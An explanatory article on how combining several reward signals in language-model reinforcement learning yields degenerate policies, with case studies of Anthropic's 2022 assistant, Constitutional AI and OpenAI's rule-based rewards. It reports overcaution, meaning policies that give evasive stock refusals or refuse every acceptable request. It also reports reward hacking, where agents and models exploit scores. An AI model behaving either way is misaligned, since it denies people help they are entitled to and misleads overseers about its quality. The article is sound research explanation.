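# Degenerate policies produced by combining multiple reward signals

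## How a model is trained on several rewards at once

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then use a second stage, post-training, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

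Developers want a model's responses to be helpful, safe and correct, and often short or in a particular format, so they usually combine several scores into a single number. That number can rise throughout training while the model settles into behaviour the developers didn't want, such as refusing every question on a sensitive subject or giving short, wrong answers in perfect format. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training a *policy*, and a policy that has collapsed in this way is a *degenerate policy*.

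### The training loop

For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and the model answers by sampling from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. Training raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

In each training round, the model receives a prompt and samples one or more responses, called *rollouts*. Graders score the rollouts, and the algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples from the changed model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that every update changes the material the model learns from afterwards, so an error in the feedback can carry forward into later rounds. The algorithm can also reinforce only what the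 model samples. Once a behaviour stops appearing in the rollouts, it earns no score, and the algorithm has little information it could use to bring the behaviour back.

### Where the scores come from

Some scores come from a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a single number. To train one, people (or another AI system) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Zhang and colleagues' survey recommends learned graders for qualities that are hard to check with code, such as helpfulness. It also lists their weaknesses: systematic biases, such as a bias about length, uncertain judgments of individual responses, and unreliable scores when the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data. If developers optimise a policy far enough against such an imperfect score, the score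 keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

Other scores come from a program. In mathematics, the check can be as simple as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives a response 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests; for format, it looks for the required pattern. Such a checker has no subjective preferences for a policy to exploit, but it covers only what its programmer thought to specify. In formal verification, for example, a program has to satisfy a mathematical specification. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which weak specifications let models raise their rate of verified success without implementing the intended solutions.

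### The penalty for moving away from the start

Chasing scores alone can carry a model a long way from ordinary language. The usual safeguard is a penalty for distance from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood when this stage of training began. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, write the resulting objective for one response as

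$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so people call this the KL penalty. If training has made a response four times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 1.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.14 from its score.

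The penalty is better at preventing collapse onto responses the reference policy almost never gives than onto bland ones it already gives now and then. Suppose training pushes the policy towards a string of gibberish that the reference policy would produce once in a million attempts. The penalty for producing it every time is about 1.4 at the same $\beta$. For a stock refusal that the reference policy already gives to a certain prompt 5% of the time, the penalty for giving it every time is only 0.3. Collapsing onto the refusal then improves on the reference policy's training objective if the refusal scores more than 0.3 above the reference policy's average response. These figures are only illustrations, but the penalty is always smaller for collapse onto a response that the reference policy gives more often.

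### Advantage, PPO and GRPO

A rollout's raw score is a poor guide to how strongly to reinforce it, because a score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. Algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is the rollout's score minus some baseline.

If a prompt has two sampled responses scoring 0.9 and 0.5, and the baseline is their average, 0.7, the first response has an advantage of +0.2 and becomes more likely, while the second has −0.2 and becomes less likely. Scores of 0.5 and 0.1 would give the same advantages, so the better of two poor responses is reinforced as strongly as the better of two good ones. If both responses scored 0.9, both advantages would be zero and the pair would contribute nothing to the update. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore collects only samples with nonzero advantage for its updates. A reward component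 reaches *saturation* when nearly every rollout earns the maximum on it, so it no longer separates good rollouts from bad.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two algorithms discussed here, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the expected reward. PPO also limits the size of each step so that one lucky batch cannot move the model very far. It compares a response's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

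The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It keeps the step limit but drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as in the two-response example. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has side effects when there are several rewards. It usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the training objective instead of subtracting it from each reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group. If every response in a group is the same refusal, each has an advantage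 of zero, and the reward signal contributes nothing to the policy update.

### Adding the rewards together

All of this machinery takes in one number per response. A developer who cares about $K$ different qualities has to turn $K$ scores into one, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

Each $r$ is a *reward component*, and each $w$ is a fixed weight that reflects how much the developer cares about that component. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe this weighted sum as a lossy projection. With equal weights, a response with the profile (1, 0, 0) gets the same total as one with (0, 1, 0). If the task is mathematics and the components are correctness, format and length, the first response is correct but badly formatted, and the second is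 well formatted but wrong. The learning algorithm receives a 1 for each, so it cannot distinguish them.

It is worth following this through to the advantages, since they do the actual teaching. Here is an invented group of four responses to one mathematics problem, with all weights equal to 1 and before any rescaling:

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
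| Right, untidy, too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, tidy, too long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, tidy, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, untidy, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The only correct answer gets no reinforcement, and a wrong one gets the most. Raising the weight on correctness to 3 helps, because the right answer then has the largest advantage, +1.5. But the short wrong answer still has an advantage of +0.5, so the update still reinforces it. On a problem so hard that all four responses are wrong, the weight on correctness makes no difference, because every response scores zero on correctness and the advantages come entirely from format and length.

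These small pushes can compound over many rounds. Yuan and colleagues argue that components which are easy to satisfy, or which often give reward, improve first. In their account, responses that satisfy these components then fill the rollout groups, correct answers become rare in the samples, and the signal for correctness weakens when it is most needed. They call this "shortcut lock-in".

The weakness of a summed reward is that its terms are independent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning that includes a tool-using agent, gives code for such a reward: correctness, plus a reward for grounding the answer in evidence, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. It calls this "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one." The terms other than correctness apply whether or not the answer is right.

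One alternative to the weighted sum is to train a separate copy of the model on each objective and then average the copies' parameters. Ghari and colleagues argue that this can also fail when the specialised copies have drifted too far apart for their average to be good at anything. The weighted sum remains common, partly because it works with PPO and GRPO without modifying either.

### What makes a policy degenerate

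A degenerate policy has collapsed to a narrow behaviour that scores well on the combined reward but fails the purpose the developers chose that reward for. Because its score is good, it can look like a success until somebody reads the responses or plots each reward component separately. A run with bad behaviour and a bad score is an ordinary failed run, which the developers can see on their charts.

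A degenerate policy can look like an ordinary trade-off, in which a model does worse on one goal to do better on another. Ghari and colleagues give helpfulness and harmlessness as an example of goals that conflict. A model that is more careful about drug doses will leave some people's legitimate questions unanswered. Developers can disagree about where to set the balance, but they get some safety for the help they give up. A model that refuses whenever medicine is mentioned, even when asked how to store aspirin, gives up help on the harmless questions and gains no safety in return. The boundary is a little blurry, since refusing everything is also the far end of a real trade-off. A reasonable test is whether the model could have learned another policy that does better on one goal without doing worse on the others, in which case the sacrifice was unnecessary.

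The other similar failure is the hacking of a single faulty reward, where one score fails to measure what its designers intended and the policy learns to exploit the error. Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from the failure they describe, in which every component can be meaningful and the fixed sum alone can create the trap. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) make the same claim in *Multi-Reward Hacking* and report runs in which the total reward rose while performance on the main task fell.

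A bad outcome can come from a flawed reward or from the way sound rewards are added together, and the two problems need different fixes. Zhang and colleagues collect two findings that show how a single reward can be at fault. In one, developers trained a model to query a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and rewarded answers in which the retrieved items appeared. The model could therefore earn the reward by issuing one query, copying an item from the result, and stopping. In the other, an extra reward for citing visual evidence made hacking worse when it was checked by keyword matching, but the corresponding reward helped in a setting where the judge was a model that can read images. The second finding suggests that the checker was at fault and that no choice of weights would have fixed the problem.

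It is not always clear whether a failure comes from a bad component or from a bad sum of sound components. Suppose a length reward gives credit to short wrong answers. It measures length accurately, but the developers presumably wanted brevity in answers that were already right. The failure could be of either kind, depending on how one describes the component's job. Developers can still work out what to fix by checking each component separately. If a component's score rises while people judge that the quality it is meant to measure is falling, the grader needs repair. If every grader measures its own quality accurately and the main task still suffers, the problem is probably in the sum.

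### Agents that went in circles

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before it was applied to language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

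The boat is better read as a case of a single faulty measure than of a secondary reward outweighing a primary one. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a *shaping reward*, meaning extra reward for steps on the way to a goal, but the game had no primary reward to outweigh because it never directly rewarded progress around the course.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn two things at once: to keep a simulated bicycle upright and to ride it to a destination. The agent did well when it only had to balance. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that in this task the agent controlled the turning force on the handlebars and could lean, and that its only feedback was a punishment when it fell. After about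 500 falls, on average, it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

Training the agent to reach the destination was harder. In their first experiments the two researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and was not penalised on the other half. In Klassen's simplified example, the agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore nets +2 and a step back −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point, and an agent that never reaches the goal can eventually collect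 more than one that does.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed a fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They gave each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that grows as the agent gets closer to the goal, and based the bonus only on changes in it. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the toy version, a step back now loses the 3 points that a step forward gained, so circling earns no bonus and still loses a point per step. Ng et al. proved that any policy that was best before adding a bonus of this form is still best after it.

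That guarantee does not apply to most of the rewards that developers add for language models. It holds because the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, which is desirable when the bonus is only a guide to the goal. A developer who adds a reward for brevity or safety wants the best policy to change, and has to judge from the model's behaviour whether it changed as intended.

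## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and its stock refusals

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was training a chat assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and many of the early versions gave the same stock reply to anything that sounded sensitive. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described the failure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and traced much of it to an instruction they had given their raters. The models are now four years old, and Anthropic changed its method before the end of that year. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conspicuous refusals of innocent questions have become less prominent since the chat models of 2023. The case is still a good one to start with because it involves only two goals.

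### One score for two goals

Anthropic collected human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In both cases, a crowdworker chatted with a model and picked one of two possible responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. For helpfulness, workers asked for advice or gave the model a task, then picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to use offensive language or help with something like a bank robbery, a practice called *red teaming*, and picked the *more harmful* response. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

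The responses came from better models as the project went on, and the balance between the two kinds of data shifted:

| Which models wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A language model tuned to imitate a polite assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing only the best-scoring of (usually) 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

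Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model, which they call a preference model, on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming pairs. The preferred response was the one the worker had picked in a helpfulness pair, but the one the worker had not picked in a red-teaming pair.

A single reward model scored both helpfulness and harmlessness, with no explicit weighted sum. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may in effect have learned to classify the conversation first and then score the response accordingly, judging a reply to someone asking for a recipe on usefulness and a reply to a would-be bank robber on harmlessness. The developers still weighted the two goals, through the proportion of each kind of comparison used to train the reward model and of each kind of prompt used to train the policy.

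The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, it did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and a model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense because the more helpful answer to someone planning a burglary is usually the more harmful one. A large reward model could still learn both from a mixture. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness data by ten cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Limited reward model capacity therefore probably doesn't explain what went wrong.

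For the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues took about 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and added 369,000 that a language model had written in the same style. They trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty of strength 0.001, a hundredth of the value in the earlier examples. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score. On their scale, raters would prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. They say the penalty may have been unnecessary, and it can't have done much to stop a policy from settling on one reply.

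### The same reply to every sensitive question

Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies very often gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions". They cite the example of a policy that recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and write that such responses greatly limited the models' usefulness.

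In December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and that one objectionable message could make it give evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. An *evasive answer* is a stock refusal or deflection, such as "I can't answer that," that is harmless because it has no substance. Advice to see a therapist has substance and is good for some people, but it becomes a stock reply when the policy also gives it to someone grumbling about a colleague.

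### Splitting the score by type of prompt

Bai and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's progress on each goal by sampling its responses to held-out prompts at intervals during training. They scored the responses with the reward model and plotted separate averages for helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts.

These averages need a baseline, because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Bai and colleagues used the scores that the same reward model gave to responses in the human comparison data, again separating the two kinds, to see the ordinary range for each.

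The policy's helpfulness score was within the ordinary range for the helpfulness data, but its harmlessness score was in the upper tail of the harmlessness data. Its average reply to a red-teaming prompt therefore scored higher than most of the replies the crowdworkers had compared. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and had probably under-optimised for helpfulness. They added that one would expect such a policy to be very hard to red-team and not very helpful, which fits the behaviour they had seen.

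Scoring in the upper tail is risky for a policy because the reward model has learned from few examples there. But the chart alone doesn't prove the diagnosis, since a policy that handled every hostile request superbly would also score in the upper tail, and Bai and colleagues scored the policy with the same reward model they had trained it on. The diagnosis is convincing because they had also read the replies. The claim about helpfulness is weaker, as their "likely" suggests. A score in the ordinary range leaves room for improvement, but the chart can't show how much further training would have raised it.

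### Why a non-answer wins

Bai and colleagues think a model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts just by saying something like "I can't answer that." This requires it to recognise harmful requests, which they expect to be easier to learn than being helpful. They don't explain why the policy would learn this response rather than a thoughtful refusal, which is also harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and the scorer checks only for harm, giving 1 if it finds none. A careful reply that explains why this is a bad idea and offers help with the breakup scores 1 nine times out of ten. One time in ten it includes some detail that the scorer penalises and gets 0.2, so its average is 0.92.

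| Reply | Harm score | Advantage when all three replies are equally common | Advantage once the first reply has disappeared | Usefulness (not scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to get in | 0 | −0.64 | – | 0 |
| "I can't answer that." | 1.00 | +0.36 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Careful reply | 0.92 | +0.28 | −0.04 | 0.8 |

At first, training reinforces both harmless replies. Once the policy stops giving out instructions, the average reward rises above the careful reply's score, and each update then makes that reply a little rarer. Even a careful reply that never made a mistake would only tie with the non-answer, so the policy would gain nothing by learning the harder of the two. If the scorer had also counted usefulness, even with a weight of 0.2, the careful reply would have scored 1.08 against 1.00 for the non-answer.

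The real reward model also learned from helpfulness comparisons, but the labels on its red-teaming examples concerned only harm.

### What the crowdworkers had picked

Bai and colleagues use the term "hostage negotiator" for the behaviour their model lacked, which was explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. They considered collecting more harmlessness data to fill in the upper tail, but saw that if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

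Bai and colleagues blame the stock refusals on the instruction to pick the more harmful response. Picking the worse of two responses also identifies the better one, but the conversation then continues from the worse one. If one reply to the question about the email account is a thoughtful refusal and the other offers tips, the worker picks the tips, and the next pair of responses continues a conversation in which the assistant is already helping. A few turns later, both responses may be harmful. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so most of them came after the first turn. Bai and colleagues write that beyond that turn their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query might look like.

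Anthropic told workers to pick the more harmful reply so that they could trick and exploit the models as fully as possible, for other research on harm. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and some found this so confusing that they made labelling errors.

An outside audit of the comparison data, which Anthropic released, supports this account. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) classified the preferred responses in a random tenth of the red-teaming conversations, about 4,200. The researchers judged 11.8% acceptable, but that group includes plain refusals on safety grounds, so the share of real hostage negotiation must have been smaller. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for clarification. The remaining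 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The researchers did the classifying themselves, but even a fairly large error would leave good examples in the minority. The audit also suggests that the instruction wasn't the only cause, because the 2022 models may seldom have produced a good response for workers to choose.

The audit may help explain why the stock replies spread to questions that were only remotely sensitive. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the two parts of the dataset share almost no subjects. The helpfulness conversations cluster around topics such as cooking, history and holidays, and the red-teaming ones around topics such as digital piracy, alcohol and relationships. A reward model that sorts conversations by type could easily treat an ordinary complaint about a boyfriend as a red-teaming prompt. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish"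 also appear more often in the red-teaming part, and when Chehbouni and colleagues trained small models on the data, the resulting over-caution varied across demographic groups.

Anthropic's two papers differ somewhat on the instructions given to raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues write that they asked workers to choose the more *harmless* response, which probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. They mention the opposite instruction, to choose the more harmful response, only in a footnote, as another possible cause of the evasiveness. Under either instruction, raters compared responses on harm alone and had no reason to mark down an empty one.

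There is also some evidence that the reward model already scored evasive responses higher before reinforcement learning amplified this tendency. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) tested rejection sampling, in which the system draws several responses and shows the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. This made the model particularly hard to red-team, and the paper reports a qualitative impression that the responses tended to be "harmless by being evasive". Since rejection sampling doesn't change the policy, this impression points to the reward model as the source of the evasiveness.

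In the previous section's terms, the harmlessness component was faulty because it gave a non-answer the maximum score. The proportions of the mixture affected how widely the assistant used that non-answer.

### More helpfulness prompts

Bai and colleagues trained the policy on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts and report that this partially resolved the problem.

Reducing the share of red-teaming prompts would help only partly, as a small invented calculation shows. Suppose the policy can't tell which messages about unhappy relationships came from red-teaming. A stock reply scores 2 points more than a proper answer when the message is a red-teaming prompt and 1 point less when it is a sincere request for help. If half of these messages are red-teaming, the stock reply gains 0.5 on average, and the policy learns to use it for all of them. If only a quarter are, it loses 0.25 on average,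 and the policy learns to answer. On plainly hostile messages, however, the stock reply still beats a careful one whatever the mixture, so changing the proportions can make stock replies less common but can't teach the policy to respond carefully to hostility.

The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. Bai and colleagues don't give the rate of stock replies or the fraction of helpfulness prompts before and after the change. The clearest evidence is in an appendix on their final model. During training, they measured how often the policy gave a higher probability to the better response in a held-out pair. This didn't improve on harmlessness pairs, which they suspect was because of the large fraction of helpfulness prompts. So the change probably hurt harmlessness, but they don't measure its benefit.

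The final model was useful on ordinary requests. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warn that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", so this result has little bearing on sensitive ones. Adding up the comparison data gives a helpfulness share of about 51% in the first batch and about 73% overall. The reward model had therefore changed as well as the prompts, and it is unknown how much each contributed to the difference between the early and final models.

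Bai and colleagues ran the final model on a published set of sensitive questions, drew 17 responses to each, ranked them with the reward model and printed the median one, which makes it hard to cherry-pick. Many of the replies are reasonable, but some are still evasive. The model gave direct advice to somebody with a violent husband and to somebody worried about HIV. When asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, it disagreed and explained why. But when a person asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, it replied that it didn't understand the question and asked for clarification. It also claimed not to understand a question that assumed Muslims are terrorists, when it would have been better to challenge the premise. Occasionally it ended the conversation without writing anything, and Bai and colleagues left these empty replies out of the printed samples.

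The reply to the suicidal person is the worst of these. A rater who looks only for harmful content will find none in it, but a suicidal person who gets no help may still come to harm.

Bai and colleagues also report that tuning the balance between the two goals can produce models that are extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or models that almost always engage. Tuning did not reliably produce the better behaviour, which is to engage without doing harm. The researchers recommended collecting data in which workers pick the best response, but did not do so in that project. To fix the problem, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels altogether later that year.

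In *Constitutional AI*, which tested that remedy, Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy on the old human preference data, then told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The policy's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, and they suspect that it was becoming more and more evasive. The fall fits the account of the labels well, since changing what raters were asked to value was enough to turn the apparent progress into decline. The comparison is imperfect, though. The raters came from a different company, and slightly over half of the training prompts were red-teaming prompts, so the runs did not test the helpfulness-heavy mixture that had partly solved the problem in April.

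The assistant is no longer in use, but its training data is. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) counts more than 28,000 downloads of the dataset a month and at least 501 public reward models trained on it. In that study's tests, reward models trained only on the harmlessness data did best overall but, as the 2022 case would suggest, did worse on tasks where an appropriate answer is better than a refusal.

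## Three attempts to make a non-answer score less

Anthropic's 2022 assistant fell back on stock refusals because raters judged replies to hostile prompts only on harm, and a stock refusal contains none. A remedy has to make such a refusal score lower than a thoughtful reply. Anthropic tried replacing the human judgments of harm with a language model's. OpenAI later tried adding written rules to a helpfulness reward, and then multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score.

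### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but used no human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a language model apply it in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered hostile prompts, often harmfully. Bai and colleagues then told it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, four times in all. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The rewritten reply advises against breaking in because it invades the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites for about 183,000 hostile prompts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They found that the rewrites were rarely evasive.

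Careful refusals were scarce in the 2022 data, but after this fine-tuning the policy produced them from the first round of reinforcement learning, so that training could reinforce them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each hostile prompt. Another model received the conversation, both replies and one of 16 principles, formatted as a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this second model gave the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

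None of the 16 principles mentions evasion, but under several of them the labeller looks for a reply that is helpful or thoughtful as well as harmless, and under others for the reply that answers the person in a better manner. This probably explains much of the change, since a non-answer no longer ties with a careful reply when the labeller also considers whether the person got an answer.

The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were instructed to prefer a thoughtful reply to an equally harmless evasive one, but the model that labelled the training data was not. The crowdworkers rated the new policy significantly more harmless than one trained on the old human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. Because of the instruction, part of that difference in harmlessness ratings reflects the new policy's greater willingness to engage.

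The paper calls the new policy "virtually never evasive" but gives no rate, so the evidence is the replies it prints. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the policy trained on human labels answered that it could not respond to this content, while the new policy discussed bias in the justice system. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the older policy declined again, and the new one gave advice.

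### Boilerplate in place of refusals

When Bai and colleagues trained the new policy for too long, it developed stock replies of a different kind. It became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. A user who asked whether white people are superior got a clear no, followed by an assurance that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Bai and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. The reward model presumably scored warm language slightly higher, and the policy learned to use it whether or not it suited the question.

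They describe several changes that seemed to help, judging by reading the replies:

- They rewrote some principles to steer the labeller away from replies that were preachy, accusatory or overreactive.
- They drew a principle at random for each comparison instead of using one throughout, which made the reward model more robust.
- They used the labeller's probabilities as labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.
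- When the labeller reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

That limit reduces the score gaps the reward model is trained to produce. If a label gives one reply a probability $p$ of being better, the reward model fits it exactly when that reply scores $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ more than the other. The gap is 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.4 for 80%, and 0.4 for 60%. With smaller gaps, the policy has less to gain from pushing a favoured trait to an extreme. Without any limit, the policy learned to write more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues found that a limit of 20–80% helped slightly and that 40–60% worked better.

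The fixes did not entirely remove the behavior. In one printed reply to a user who asks whether Asians can be trusted, the final model rebuts the stereotype and then suggests that the user seek therapy.

### The same method without helpfulness data

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether the constitution could be reduced to roughly one idea, "do what's best for humanity". They mainly wanted to know whether this would stop a model from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, but the experiment also turned out to be a good test of what keeps a policy from becoming evasive.

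They trained two policies against reward models built on that idea. One reward model learned only from 97,706 AI-labelled comparisons, and the other learned from those plus an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness. Both policies started from the same partly trained helpful model and received the same prompts.

The policy trained without helpfulness data was at its best around step 250 and then became evasive. Kundu and colleagues print its replies, at several points in training, to a question about what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school. Its first reply described pranks and stealing cafeteria food, and at step 100 it proposed quietly observing people. At step 250 it disclaimed any desires but still discussed the idea. By step 400 it replied that it was not designed to answer such questions, and at step 500 it gave a list of support hotlines. The policy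 trained with helpfulness data did not become evasive in this way.

Half of the training prompts in both runs were requests for help, so the 2022 remedy of adding more helpfulness prompts is not enough by itself. If the reward model has never learned to value useful answers, adding more requests for help won't train the policy to answer them. Kundu and colleagues only hypothesize that the missing data explains the difference, and the runs differed in one other way, since the mixed reward model used labels rounded to 0 or 1. But rounding gave worse results in *Constitutional AI*, so it is unlikely to explain why the mixed version did better.

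Crowdworkers, again told to mark down evasion, rated the evasive policy less harmless late in training. But an automatic scorer that estimated only how harmful a conversation was rated it the most harmless of the policies compared, which included one trained with the original constitution. If the researchers had relied on the automatic score, they would have picked the worst assistant.

### Rules added to a helpfulness reward

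*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case at OpenAI, in which a policy refused every acceptable request in the test set and got a perfect score for safety. The team had trained the policy's reward model on human comparisons, only 1% of which concerned safety.

Mu and colleagues found the cause by comparing the reward model's average scores for refusals and for real answers to harmless prompts. The scores were almost the same, and refusals were much easier to write. Annotators had ranked several replies to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal ranked as a bad reply. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as the good example three times as often as the bad one. They replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal, trained again, and got a policy that no longer refused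 everything.

Their alternative skips the step of teaching a reward model through examples. They break the desired behaviour into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. Each prompt also has a target type of response, which may be a plain refusal, a gentler one for somebody at risk of self-harm, or full compliance. The reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

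$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is one of the graded probabilities, and each $w_i$ is its weight. Some of the $\phi_i$ combine propositions into classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

This is a weighted sum, with the weights fitted to ranked examples. Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies to each training prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. The rules determine how these should rank. A fitting procedure then looks for weights that give each better reply a total at least 1 point above each worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 2.5 points. Favouring it by more would not improve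 the fit, which keeps the rules from overwhelming the helpfulness score. Weights that the researchers set by hand generally produced more refusals of acceptable requests, though they could also make the policy safer.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI wanted to keep the short refusal. Under Mu and colleagues' example policy, the ideal response to a request for criminal help is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, and anything more counts against the reply. The same refusal scores highest on a request for a bomb recipe but badly on a question about baseball. When asked about the perfect strategy for stealing a base, the policy trained on the corrected human data refused to discuss it, while the rule-trained policy answered.

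Members of the research team who didn't know which policy had written which reply judged responses to 353 prompts:

| Reward used in training | Replies with disallowed content | Refusals of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

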